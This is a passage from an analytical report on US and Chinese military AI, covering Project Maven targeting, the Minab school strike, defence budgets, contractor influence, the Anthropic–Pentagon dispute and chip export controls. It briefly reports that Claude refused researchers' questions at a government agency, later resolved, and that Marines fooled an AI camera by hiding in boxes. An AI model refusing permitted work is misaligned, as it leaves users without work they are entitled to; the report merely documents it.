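The third step produces guesses, and when real targets are rare, most of the objects that even a good program marks as targets can be wrong. Suppose an area contains 10 missile launchers and 20,000 ordinary trucks. If the program marks 95% of the launchers and wrongly marks one truck in 1,000, it will mark nine or ten launchers and 20 trucks, so about two-thirds of its marks will be wrong. People have to remove these errors before the fifth step. Toh and Ayoub warn that operators may become too willing to accept the software's recommendations and may start to see people on a screen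 as data points.

### The Iran war and the school in Minab

American forces had already used Maven's tools to find targets in Iraq, Syria and Yemen, but the scale was much larger in the Iran war. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, cites an official of the agency that runs part of Maven. The official said that computer vision raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000.

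The military carried out more than 13,000 strikes before the ceasefire, about 340 a day. If the official's figures are right, the software could handle many times more targets than the military struck, so finding targets no longer limited the campaign. Steckler, a former army aviation officer, notes that this speed brought no strategic success. He compares it with Vietnam, where the number of bombs dropped was a notoriously poor measure of progress.

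Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. American officials quoted in the press blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

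The military used AI heavily in this campaign, and the strike killed children. Nobody has shown publicly whether software proposed the school as a target or a planner chose it from an old list. If the intelligence was out of date, a planner working without AI could have made the same mistake.

Speed still matters because it leaves less time for somebody to notice an error. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets needs about 167 hours, which is a full day's work for 21 people. Reviewing 5,000 targets would take 104 people. The military could assign that many people, but the ten minutes are useful only if the reviewer can check the target against information newer than the record used to select it. Toh and Ayoub found that the Pentagon had sharply cut its efforts to test major weapons and to assess the risk of civilian harm, which will make such errors harder to catch and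 learn from.

### The money

In a fiscal year 2020 budget sheet, the Department of Defense asked for $221 million for Project Maven and expected to need about $45 million in each of the next four years. Military demand then grew much faster than planned. Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon intends to spend nearly $1.3 billion on the Maven Smart System through 2029, almost three times what it originally budgeted in 2024.

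For 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, about 1.3% of a defence budget of roughly $1 trillion. That figure is a poor measure of AI spending because it includes remotely piloted drones, which may use little AI, and excludes secret programmes, as well as software for maintenance, supplies and much intelligence work.

The Brennan Center's larger total, at least $75 billion for AI-driven programmes since 2016, needs similar care. Five items in Toh and Ayoub's report add up to exactly that sum:

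| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Golden Dome missile defence | $25 billion |
| Army augmented-reality headsets | up to $22 billion |
| Palantir software for the army | up to $10 billion |
| Air force drones that fly with crewed jets | about $9 billion |
| Cloud computing | up to $9 billion |

Three of these are spending ceilings. The headset contract had produced no effective prototype before the army moved it from Microsoft to the weapons company Anduril. Most of Golden Dome's money will probably go to interceptors and sensors. The total is what the Pentagon has planned to spend on programmes that use AI, which is far more than it has spent on AI itself.

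President Trump has requested $1.5 trillion for defence in 2027. Bloomberg Government reported a huge proposed increase for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over Replicator. The group's $54.6 billion share alone would be four times the whole 2026 request for autonomy. Congress will decide the final budget, and an increase of that size would be hard to spend well in one year, but the request shows the administration's priorities.

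### The contractors' influence

Palantir's defence revenue rose from $15 million in 2011 to $903 million in 2025, and Anduril's from $27 million in 2019 to $912 million. The established companies are still far larger. Lockheed Martin took in $76 billion in 2025, about 40 times as much as Palantir and Anduril together.

Toh and Ayoub argue that the newcomers' influence goes well beyond their revenue. In 2025 four technology executives, including Palantir's chief technology officer and others from Meta and OpenAI, joined the army reserve as lieutenant colonels to advise on AI. A former senior director at Anduril became the army's under secretary, although he said he would give up his stock and stay out of most matters affecting the company. Anduril has opened factories in several states, which gives members of Congress local jobs to protect. Palantir spent $4.4 million on lobbying in 2025,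 about twice what it spent in 2020. Lockheed spent more, at $11.7 million, but Palantir spent about 30 times as much for each dollar of Pentagon revenue.

Toh and Ayoub think ideas matter even more than money. Company leaders present AI as the difference between winning and losing a war, and themselves as the only people able to supply it. Ayoub told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that leading AI companies were "framing too much regulation as a national security liability". Contract documents obtained by The Intercept (2026) show that the Pentagon expected AI companies to help shape how it used their products in war.

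Companies' influence on the buildup resembles that of the coalitions Jack Snyder blamed for overexpansion. But the timing fits his explanation poorly, because China's forces have grown quickly. The companies have not all pushed in the same direction either. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested its work on Maven, and Google let the contract lapse. Companies probably made the buildup faster and less careful, but they are unlikely to have caused it.

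### The dispute with Anthropic

The most public resistance came from Anthropic, which was already supplying the military. In July 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, according to Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. In a January 2026 memo, Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

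Anthropic wanted exceptions for fully autonomous weapons, because it said current models were not reliable enough, and for mass domestic surveillance of Americans, which it said would violate fundamental rights. The company had started with 25 pages of restrictions, according to New York Times reporting summarised in Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*. It apparently did not think the word "lawful" was enough. There is some reason to doubt that the word would prevent such surveillance, because military agencies have bought phone location data from brokers without a warrant.

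The Pentagon's position also has some merit. A company that sells a fighter jet has no say in which lawful missions it flies, and voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. Commanders also need to know that a tool will work during an operation. Still, the Pentagon could have bought from another company, and by May 2026 it had agreements to use eight other companies' models on classified systems. The dispute became much more serious because the government did more than end its contract.

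On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", which allows the Pentagon to bar a supplier's products from its own work and its contractors' work. He signed the formal decision on 3 March, under two laws. Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results.

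In August a judge in Northern California found the first designation to be "unlawful retaliation" against the company (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law behind the first designation requires a bad motive on the supplier's part, while the appeals court decided that the law behind the second requires only a reasonable fear of harm. The dissenting judge disagreed with that reading.

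The government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the company had since resolved the refusals, and the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after delivery. The judges thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory update it.

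Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request a week later, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They pointed out that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before he completed the legal process for it. On 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed similar rulings three times since 2018.

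### Why the NSA kept testing Mythos

In April, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that spies on foreign communications and protects American military networks, was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that the military was broadening its use of the company's tools while arguing in court that those tools threatened national security.

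NSA officials argued that giving up Mythos would make it much harder to find and repair weaknesses in American military systems. They also used it to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, and to test whether it could break into the best-protected ones. A recently departed senior official called stopping altogether "unilateral disarmament". Citing the Financial Times, Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* reported that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to help.

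Defence and attack are hard to separate in this work because both begin with finding a flaw. If American and Chinese networks both use the flawed software, the NSA can tell the maker, which protects everybody, or keep quiet and use the flaw to break in. In Jervis's terms, rivals cannot tell the two purposes apart, so even if the NSA used Mythos only for repairs, Beijing would have to assume otherwise.

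Access was also uneven. In April the civilian agency that helps defend power grids and other infrastructure did not have Mythos, although Axios reported that Anthropic had briefed it on the model. The administration had been shrinking that agency for a year, so its lack of access is only weak evidence that officials cared more about attack than defense.

The ban did not hold elsewhere either. In mid-July the air force told large contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons software by 1 September, but about a month later it told them they did not have to yet. These reversals suggest the Pentagon depends on a few private companies more than a dominant military would like.

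### Eight bottlenecks

Hegseth wrote that the United States must "build on its lead" in integrating AI. Steckler studied autonomous drones and interviewed people in the Pentagon, the defence industry and Ukraine's armed forces to assess how far American forces had integrated AI. He concluded that American military AI still consists mostly of narrow tools for intelligence, targeting and logistics, and grouped the obstacles to wider use into eight bottlenecks.

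The first problems are technical. A drone has to carry its own computer and battery, and the best object-detection programs perform about 30% worse on such small computers than in the laboratory. Enemies will also try to fool these programs. American Marines once got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees.

Cultural inertia can keep a military practice in place after the evidence for it has weakened. In Iraq in 2006, pairing helicopters with drones raised the mission success rate from about 80% to as much as 95%, according to the officer in command. The army later paired its helicopters with the Shadow, an ageing drone, and kept the arrangement until 2025, even though units had begun to leave the drones at home. Steckler's squadron won an award in 2021 partly for its commitment to the pairing.

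Bureaucratic processes help explain why Replicator fell so far short of its target. Hicks gave it no budget of its own, so the armed services paid for it and chose the aircraft. They mostly bought the Switchblade, which costs about $100,000, while many disposable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

Some members of Congress are a political obstacle because they protect old programmes that provide jobs in their districts. For more than ten years they have stopped the air force from retiring the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, and spending the money saved on a newer one.

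Industrial problems may be the hardest to solve with money alone. Chinese companies hold 90% of the American commercial drone market, and American manufacturers rely on China for batteries and rare earth minerals. One company told reporters that building a drone in the United States cost about 100 times as much because rules bar Chinese parts from weapons.

Meeting testing requirements takes years, often for good reason. The army's THAAD missile defence system went under contract in 1992 but did not enter service until 2008, after a series of failures that its maker blamed on rushed development. Hegseth's effort to remove delays could repeat the mistake of rushing development.

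Integration means changing training, supply, units and tactics so that the new systems work together. Oversight means keeping people responsible for the use of force. Steckler wants to modernise oversight and testing without abolishing them, because soldiers will not use weapons they do not trust.

In one encouraging exception, a small American company with a $30 million contract copied Iran's Shahed drone and had its version, the LUCAS, flying in combat in less than a year. Steckler also expects a war with a major power to remove most of the bottlenecks, though perhaps too late.

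His study is stronger evidence against dominance in drones than in AI generally. He chose autonomous drones partly because they are among the hardest cases, and software spreads more easily, as Maven did. A lead also depends on what rivals can do, and their armies have bottlenecks too, so the United States could be slow and still be ahead.

### The case for superiority

The government's case for seeking superiority starts from geography. Taiwan is about 10,000 km from California and less than 200 km from the Chinese coast. If the two countries had equal forces, China would have the advantage there, because it could use nearly all of its forces and the United States could use only some. American officials can therefore argue that they need a large overall advantage to match China where a war is most likely. The same argument applies to defending Japan and other distant allies, some of which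 could build nuclear weapons if the United States failed to protect them.

The threat from China is also real and growing. It has more ships, missiles and soldiers than the United States can expect to match, and it showed new drones and missiles at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. Better technology is one of the few ways to offset those numbers, as it was in Europe in the 1970s. If superiority prevents a war over Taiwan, it could save far more lives than would be lost through hurried adoption.

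The argument for speed is better than its critics allow. American experts think China is about six months or less behind in the most advanced models. An army's real advantage depends on that lead and on how long each side takes to put a model into use:

advantage in the field = lead in models + rival's delay − own delay

Slow adoption can erase a short lead in AI. If the United States leads by six months and China needs nine months to put a new model into service, a US adoption time of 18 months would leave US forces using models three months older than China's (6 + 9 − 18 = −3). If the United States instead meets Hegseth's target of about one month, its models will be about 14 months newer.

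But speed is unlikely to bring lasting dominance, because if China also cuts its delay to one month, the American advantage falls back to six months. The United States would then have accepted the risks of hurried testing for the same advantage it started with, and both countries would be using less reliable systems. This resembles the arms race in the Stag Hunt.

The argument from Taiwan also supports a more limited aim than Hegseth's. It justifies enough drones, missiles and software to stop an invasion, which is roughly what Hicks proposed in 2023, but it does not require dominance over every adversary for the foreseeable future. American leaders may think a limited aim is unsafe because nobody knows what China will be able to do in ten years, and Chinese leaders can reason the same way about the United States. Mearsheimer gives this uncertainty as the reason states never stop seeking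 more power.

### The five answers

1. **The threat.** ISIS was a real enemy but a small part of the case for military AI. China is a strong rival, and the danger to Taiwan is serious. Officials named China in 2019 and 2023, but Hegseth named no country in his 2026 memo.
2. **The growth of aims.** The aims grew from sorting drone video to dominance in military AI, though the wish to stay ahead was there from the start. Fear of China, the success of the early tools and the interests of contractors all contributed. Safeguards changed more than aims did.
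3. **The lead.** The United States can find and strike targets with AI on a scale that few if any states can match, and it is up to about six months ahead of China in the best models. It has no lead in cheap drones.
4. **The rivals' response.** China is close behind in models and dominates the drone market, and Iran kept hitting American bases despite Maven. The lead is too recent to meet the ten-year test, and the evidence so far points away from lasting dominance.
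5. **Control over others.** In January 2026 American forces attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, which is control over another country's politics by the definition used here. The military reportedly used Claude in the raid, but it is unclear what for. American forces also used AI throughout the bombing of Iran, whose government was still in power in June. The buildup has therefore served coercion at least once, though the United States could probably have done much of this without AI.

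## China: a military built to catch up, and how others read it

American officials who want to speed up military AI usually point to China, while Chinese officials say their own forces are behind. China's State Council Information Office wrote in a white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019), that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries", and accused the United States of seeking "absolute military superiority". Anthony Cordesman, in CSIS's *China's New 2019 Defense White Paper* (2019), read the paper as a response to the American strategy documents of 2017 and 2018, which had treated China as a main rival.

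### What "intelligentized" warfare means

Chinese strategists divide military modernization into three stages. Mechanization gives an army better machines, informatization connects them through networks and sensors, and intelligentization adds AI to analyse the data and help commanders decide. For example, a mechanized force has a missile that can sink a ship, and an informatized force can send the ship's position from a satellite to the missile's crew. An intelligentized force would use software to pick the ship out of thousands of radar returns, predict its course, and propose which missile to fire and when.

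PLA planners want this software partly for what they call system destruction warfare, which means paralysing an enemy by hitting the links that hold its forces together. Suppose ten missile batteries depend on two radars, and each target takes two missiles to destroy. An attacker would need 20 missiles for the batteries but only four for the radars. The hard part is finding which links matter, which takes a lot of data. According to the Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), an annual report to Congress, the PLA's core concept for a war with the United States is to use big data and AI to find such weak points quickly.

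The idea entered the PLA's teaching around 2020, when its National Defense University revised its textbook, *Science of Military Strategy*, to reflect the shift from informatized to intelligentized war. The editors gave this reason in a postscript quoted in the Jamestown Foundation's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) calls the new edition a decisive turn in doctrine. Practice has changed more slowly. The Pentagon found that the PLA was still developing its theory of intelligentized warfare in 2024. China's latest five-year plan again calls for modernising military theory, and Tang (2026), in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, infers from this that the country's leaders are dissatisfied with the results so far.

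### The goals for 2027, 2035 and 2049

At the Communist Party's 2022 congress, the Chinese leader Xi Jinping promised to speed up work on "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2022). The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, in EUCLERA's English translation, uses almost the same wording and adds "counter-capabilities", presumably ways of stopping an enemy's drones and AI.

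| Date | Goal that China has announced | What the Pentagon thinks it involves |
|---|---|---|
| 2027, the PLA's centenary | Faster combined progress in mechanization, informatization and intelligentization | Being able to win a war over Taiwan, hold back the United States and deter other countries in the region |
| 2035 | Largely complete military modernisation | Among other things, nine aircraft carriers instead of three |
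| 2049 | "World-class forces" | Power to act worldwide, as part of an ambition to replace the United States as the strongest country |

China's announced military goals are too vague to check. The Pentagon's versions are more specific, but they rest largely on its interpretation of Chinese military writings. Even if the PLA has orders to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027, Xi may not have decided to start one. Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, calls 2027 a "waypoint to a waypoint" because the larger goals lie beyond it. A "world-class" military could mean one equal to the American military or better than it.

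### The threats Beijing describes

The State Council Information Office complained about American alliances, close reconnaissance flights and the THAAD missile defence system in South Korea. In 2024 Beijing also protested when the United States sent medium-range missiles to the Philippines. These forces are close enough to strike China, and China has no comparable bases near the United States.

Recent history gives Chinese officers reasons to take American military power seriously. American precision weapons destroyed much of Iraq's army in 1991, and the United States sent aircraft carriers to support Taiwan in 1996. In 1999 American guided bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington said its planners had mistaken the building for a Serbian military office, but many people in China did not believe it.

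Beijing also describes American controls on advanced technology as an attempt to hold back its development. The Institute for China-America Studies' *China's Fifteenth Five-Year Plan* argues that the controls have entrenched China's push into AI. The government presented the plan in March 2026 and made technological dominance a core goal of national security, according to Daily Sabah's *China unveils five-year plan to 'dominate' AI, tech race* (2026). Fear of dependence has led Chinese officials, like those in Washington, to seek dominance and not only independence.

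The largest threat on Beijing's list, Taiwanese independence, is harder to accept as a threat. The State Council Information Office called supporters of independence the "gravest immediate threat" to peace in the Taiwan Strait and refused to rule out force. About 23 million people live in Taiwan under a government they elect, and the People's Republic has never ruled the island. A declaration of independence would defeat a claim that matters a great deal to many Chinese people, but it would not endanger any mainland city. Beijing can reply that an independent Taiwan might host American forces, which would be a real military problem.

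China's claims in the South China Sea raise similar doubts. In 2015 Xi said that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands, but China later equipped its outposts there with runways, radars and missiles. In 2016 an international tribunal found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights over most of the sea's resources, and China rejected the ruling. In 2017 Vietnam stopped a Spanish company's gas drilling in waters that China also claims, reportedly after China threatened to attack Vietnamese outposts. In June 2024 Chinese militiamen with axes and spears seriously injured a Filipino sailor near Second Thomas Shoal, a reef where the Philippines keeps a small garrison.

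The State Council Information Office's statement that the People's Republic "has never started any war or conflict" is also hard to reconcile with its 1979 invasion of Vietnam. Beijing calls that war a counterattack in self-defence.

### What the PLA is trying to buy

China keeps its military budgets and major weapons programmes mostly secret, but the PLA publishes many smaller requests to companies. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. The researchers used keyword searches and a language model to find and translate the documents, then read a large share of them by hand and checked important passages against the Chinese.

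The clearest pattern was an effort to counter American strengths. Many requests were for ways to find submarines from weak sonar signals, track ships by combining data from several sensors, and work out the orbits of satellites. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for targeting software, translation of Ukrainian documents, and a library of faces and voices for making deepfakes.

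These requests fit a military that wants to keep a stronger navy away from its coast. They also fit an invasion, because a fleet crossing to Taiwan would need protection from American submarines. We can't tell from the documents alone which purpose matters more.

The collection also leaves out secret projects and includes no major weapons. Most requests had small budgets, and many set deadlines of three to six months, so Probasco and colleagues think many were experiments. They could not tell which products worked or reached units, so the requests are better evidence of what the military wants than of what it has.

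CSET found 2,857 AI-related PLA contract awards from the same two years, spread over 1,560 organisations, but 11 of the 15 most frequent winners were state-owned companies or research institutes with ties to the military. The PLA does buy commercial products, including DJI drones, Unitree robot dogs and language models, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. Tang notes that the new five-year plan promises "green channels" to bring civilian technology into the armed forces faster, years after Xi made this a priority. This suggests that the ordinary channels don't work well.

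### Weaknesses in command, data and chips

The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, and its leaders doubt the judgement of their own officers. Probasco and colleagues think this is one reason it wants decision-support systems so much. Software can rank targets for an inexperienced commander, but it may also encourage leaders to keep decisions in their own hands. If they do, units will struggle when jamming cuts them off from headquarters.

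Erickson explains that the Pentagon expects the Chinese services to have trouble coordinating their strikes and checking the damage quickly enough in a bombardment of Taiwan. Corruption investigations have also removed senior officers in every service. Erickson and the Pentagon expect the removals to disrupt the PLA for a time but think they may leave it more disciplined. That is plausible if the new officers are better than the old ones and dare to report bad news.

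False reporting within the PLA is a problem for its AI as well. In March 2024 General He Weidong, then one of the PLA's top two officers under Xi but since removed from his post, criticised people who supplied poor equipment and sent false reports to their superiors. If units lie about how many of their missiles work, a planning system that uses their reports will recommend attacks they cannot carry out. After a long peace, the PLA also has few recordings of real combat on which to train its software, which helps explain why it studies the war in Ukraine so closely.

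The Pentagon judged that China trailed the West in the most advanced AI processors through 2024. Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests for chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD, and for Chinese language models trained on American hardware. The PLA's plans for intelligentized war therefore depend partly on technology that its main rival controls.

### The 2025 parade and the Fury drone

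In September 2025 China held a military parade in Beijing, with the leaders of Russia and North Korea among the guests. It included several models of drone that can fly into battle alongside crewed fighter jets. The Decoder reported that it also included uncrewed ground vehicles and underwater drones.

Pentagon officials concluded that the American combat drone programme was behind China's, three American officials told The New York Times (*Mutually automated destruction*, in The Indian Express, 2026). The government then pressed companies to move faster. In March 2026, three months ahead of schedule, Anduril began making the Fury, a self-flying combat drone that looks like some Chinese models, at a new factory near Columbus, Ohio. One defence official called this part of an effort to close the gap with China.

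The case looks like a security dilemma, though the parade changed the pace of the American programme rather than starting it. The air force had chosen Anduril to develop such a drone in April 2024, and the company announced the Ohio factory in January 2025. China did not start the contest either. The US Navy landed an experimental combat drone on an aircraft carrier in 2013, three years before a Chinese supplier flew 67 small drones in formation at an air show in Zhuhai. Each government can justify its own steps by pointing to an earlier one by the other.

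American analysts could count the types of drone on display and estimate their size and range. They could not see the software, which determines whether a drone is useful alongside a fighter, or tell how many drones China was making, whether crews had trained with them, or how they would perform under jamming. A drone on a parade truck may be a working aircraft, a prototype or a mock-up. Officials seeking money for a programme and companies making competing products have a reason to assume the worst. Still, China's huge drone industry made it reasonable to worry that production would follow quickly.

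Chinese analysts could read about the factory, its opening date and the American companies involved, since much of this was public, but they could not see how good the Fury's software was or where the United States would base the drones in a war. They also could not tell whether the early start was a response to China's parade or preparation for fighting over Taiwan. A drone that escorts American fighters could protect Taiwan's airspace, but it could also attack airfields on the Chinese coast.

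Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, says that all three powers are building AI weapons to deter one another. To deter a rival, a government has to show its weapons, which also makes them harder for the rival to ignore. China may have wanted the parade to discourage the United States from fighting over Taiwan, but one of its first results was to speed up work on a weapon that the United States might use there.

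### Security seeker, greedy state or both

Several facts suggest that China is a security seeker. Many of the PLA's requests for AI concern ways to counter American advantages, especially at sea and in space. The PLA regards itself as weaker than the American military, and the Pentagon says the PLA wants more nuclear weapons partly to offset this weakness. But the Pentagon also thinks China wants them to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan. China could have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, up from just over 600.

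Other facts point to greed, meaning that China wants more even when it is safe. Trade and travel between China and Taiwan grew under Ma Ying-jeou, Taiwan's president from 2008 to 2016, who favoured closer ties with Beijing. Yet China kept adding missiles that could reach the island. It also began its large island-building projects in the South China Sea several years before Washington made competition with China the centre of its defence strategy in 2017. The Pentagon calls China's pressure on Taiwan an attempt to force unification, which goes further than preventing independence. Plans for nine carriers and a search for overseas bases suggest wider ambitions, although China's heavy trade also gives it shipping to protect, an argument Britain made about the route to India.

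The evidence best fits a mixture of motives. China seems to fear the United States and also to want Taiwan and most of the South China Sea, and each motive strengthens the other. American forces frighten Beijing more because they stand in the way of what it wants. This makes China hard to reassure, because a promise never to attack the mainland would not satisfy a government that also wants the United States to stop protecting Taiwan. People disagree about China's motives partly because they disagree about what the existing order is. Anyone who accepts that Taiwan already belongs to China can describe an invasion as defence, but the people of Taiwan would see it as conquest.

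Much of what China does cannot settle whether it is greedy or seeks security, because both kinds of state would do it. Suppose an American analyst starts out thinking the two equally likely, and believes a greedy China would be 95% likely to build combat drones and a security seeker 90% likely. After seeing the drones, she should put the chance of greed at 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%, so she has learned almost nothing. Now suppose instead that China accepted inspected limits on landing ships, and that she thought a security seeker 50% likely to do this and a greedy state 10% likely. Starting from the same even odds, her estimate of greed should fall to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.50), or about 17%.

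Useful evidence therefore comes from choices that a fearful state and an ambitious one would make differently. If the United States withdrew its missiles from the Philippines, a cut in Chinese forces opposite Taiwan would suggest that fear mattered more, while greater Chinese pressure on the Philippines would suggest ambition did. Governments seldom run such tests because they could lose an ally if they guess wrong. A limited test, such as delaying one deployment in return for one visible Chinese step, would be less risky but also less informative.

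### Limits on military AI, and the gap between words and programmes

A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Pengyu, said that China had proposed international frameworks for military AI and favoured "a prudent and responsible attitude". In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The pledge is not binding, and neither leader was likely to hand those decisions to a machine anyway.

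China's position on other weapons is much more permissive. In a paper for UN talks in 2018, China listed five features of the autonomous weapons that concerned it: they kill, operate without human intervention throughout, cannot be stopped once started, strike indiscriminately, and learn to exceed what people expected of them. If a weapon must have all five, almost any designer could avoid the definition by adding an off switch. American officials say China is developing systems that let dozens of drones coordinate an attack without human input, and such a swarm could be legal under a ban that used this definition.

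China also says that it opposes putting weapons in space, while the PLA has requested software to track satellites and possibly target them. The requests don't establish that the PLA wants to target satellites, because they were short, the Chinese word for "target" can also mean any object that a sensor detects, and satellite operators need tracking to avoid collisions. But China did show in 2007 that it can attack satellites, when it destroyed one of its own with a missile.

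American words and programmes also conflict, though in a different way. In December 2025 the Pentagon told Congress in a report that it did not seek to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate" China. Less than three weeks later, Hegseth ordered the armed forces to pursue AI dominance. Critics on opposite sides noticed a mixed message within the report itself. Meng, Xu-Pan and Gao (2025), in *A self-defeating China report from the Pentagon*, an article in the state-run China Daily, mocked it for calling China a grave threat while speaking softly about relations. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the two stories could not be reconciled.

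China's official statements are milder than its conduct towards its neighbours, while American statements about drones have claimed more than American forces can do. As a result, Chinese planners may prepare for a dominance that the United States cannot achieve, and American planners discount peaceful Chinese statements, including any that are sincere. Outsiders can spot the American overstatement more easily because Congress, courts and journalists publish so much. Researchers have to piece together the mismatch between China's words and actions from documents such as the PLA's procurement requests, which are no longer available online.

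### The five answers

1. **The threat.** Strong American forces near China and American technology controls are real constraints on it. Taiwanese independence threatens a claim and perhaps China's military position, but not the survival of the country.
2. **The growth of aims.** The claim to Taiwan dates from 1949, so it is not a result of the buildup. Aims have grown from keeping American forces away to a world-class military with global reach. Fear of the United States and growing wealth both contributed, and Chinese planners took much of their idea of modern war from the American example.
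3. **The lead.** China leads in making small drones and has a strong missile force near its coast. It may lead in some combat drones, but a parade is poor evidence of that. It has no general lead in military AI.
4. **The rivals' response.** The United States sped up the Fury, restricted chips and moved missiles closer to China. Chinese dominance over the region is still far off, because American forces and their allies continue to contest it.
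5. **Control over others.** China has used ships, militia and threats to restrict what the Philippines and Vietnam can do in waters they claim, and Vietnam gave up drilling as a result. This makes the wider buildup imperial on a limited scale. Taiwan has not accepted Beijing's terms, and AI has played no clear part in the coercion so far.

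## American controls on AI chips

A state can keep a lead by slowing its rival as well as by building more itself. Since 2022 the United States has tried to stop China from getting the chips used to train and run the most advanced AI, and the machines that make those chips. Export controls are nonviolent and cost far less than a fleet, but they restrict a rival's civilian companies as well as its military.

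### Why the United States can withhold chips

Only a few companies can make an advanced AI chip, and nearly all are in the United States or countries friendly to it. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them with machines that print tiny circuits using extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes those machines. American firms supply other essential equipment and much of the design software.

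The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, claims authority over foreign goods if their makers used American technology. TSMC therefore needs American permission to sell certain chips to China. *United States Announces Export Controls* explains that every high-end chip had some connection to the United States in 2022, and China had no substitutes of equal quality. Ambrose (2022) reported that US citizens and green card holders also needed a licence to support advanced chip development in China, so staff already working there immediately risked breaking the rules. The United States needs other countries' help to restrict China's access. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019.

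Without those machines, a factory has to print the finest layers in several passes with older equipment. Suppose a chip has 20 such layers and each pass ruins 1% of the chips. With one pass per layer, about 82% of the chips work (0.99²⁰). With four passes per layer, only about 45% do. Chinese factories can still make fairly advanced chips, but in smaller numbers and at a higher cost. This bottleneck is harder to overcome than the uranium shortage that General Groves relied on in 1945, because a country can find new uranium deposits by searching but can't get such a machine that way.

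### From military users to the largest possible lead

Before 2022, the United States mainly blocked technology that China was likely to use for military purposes, or whose sale would end the American advantage in fields with military uses. CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) contrasts this with the policy that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced on 16 September 2022. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said the United States had previously tried to stay "only a couple of generations ahead", but for advanced chips "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

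The old approach treated a chip as safe to sell once American companies had moved two generations beyond it, but if the aim is the largest possible lead, no chip automatically becomes safe. Sullivan also pointed to the controls on Russia, which he said had forced it to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. He concluded that controls could be a "strategic asset" for hurting adversaries and wearing down their forces. Kevin Wolf, a lawyer who used to run export controls at the Commerce Department, called the speech "a transformational document" in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*.

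The rules followed three weeks later. CSIS's *Seismic Shift* described them as meant to "dramatically slow, if not freeze" China's progress. They covered civilian buyers partly because the military could get the same chips through them. That concern was reasonable, since the PLA later asked suppliers for Nvidia chips by name, but it meant that rules aimed at China's military also restricted its wider economy.

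| Date | What the controls covered |
|---|---|
| Before 2022 | Mainly military uses and users |
| October 2022 | The most advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment, for any buyer in China |
| October 2023 | The same chips for Chinese-owned companies in other countries |
| January 2025 | Limits on chip sales to most of the world (the AI Diffusion Rule, which no administration enforced) |
| January 2026 | A partial retreat: sales of some older chips to China, case by case |
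| November 2026 | Chips in foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies |

### The H200 sales

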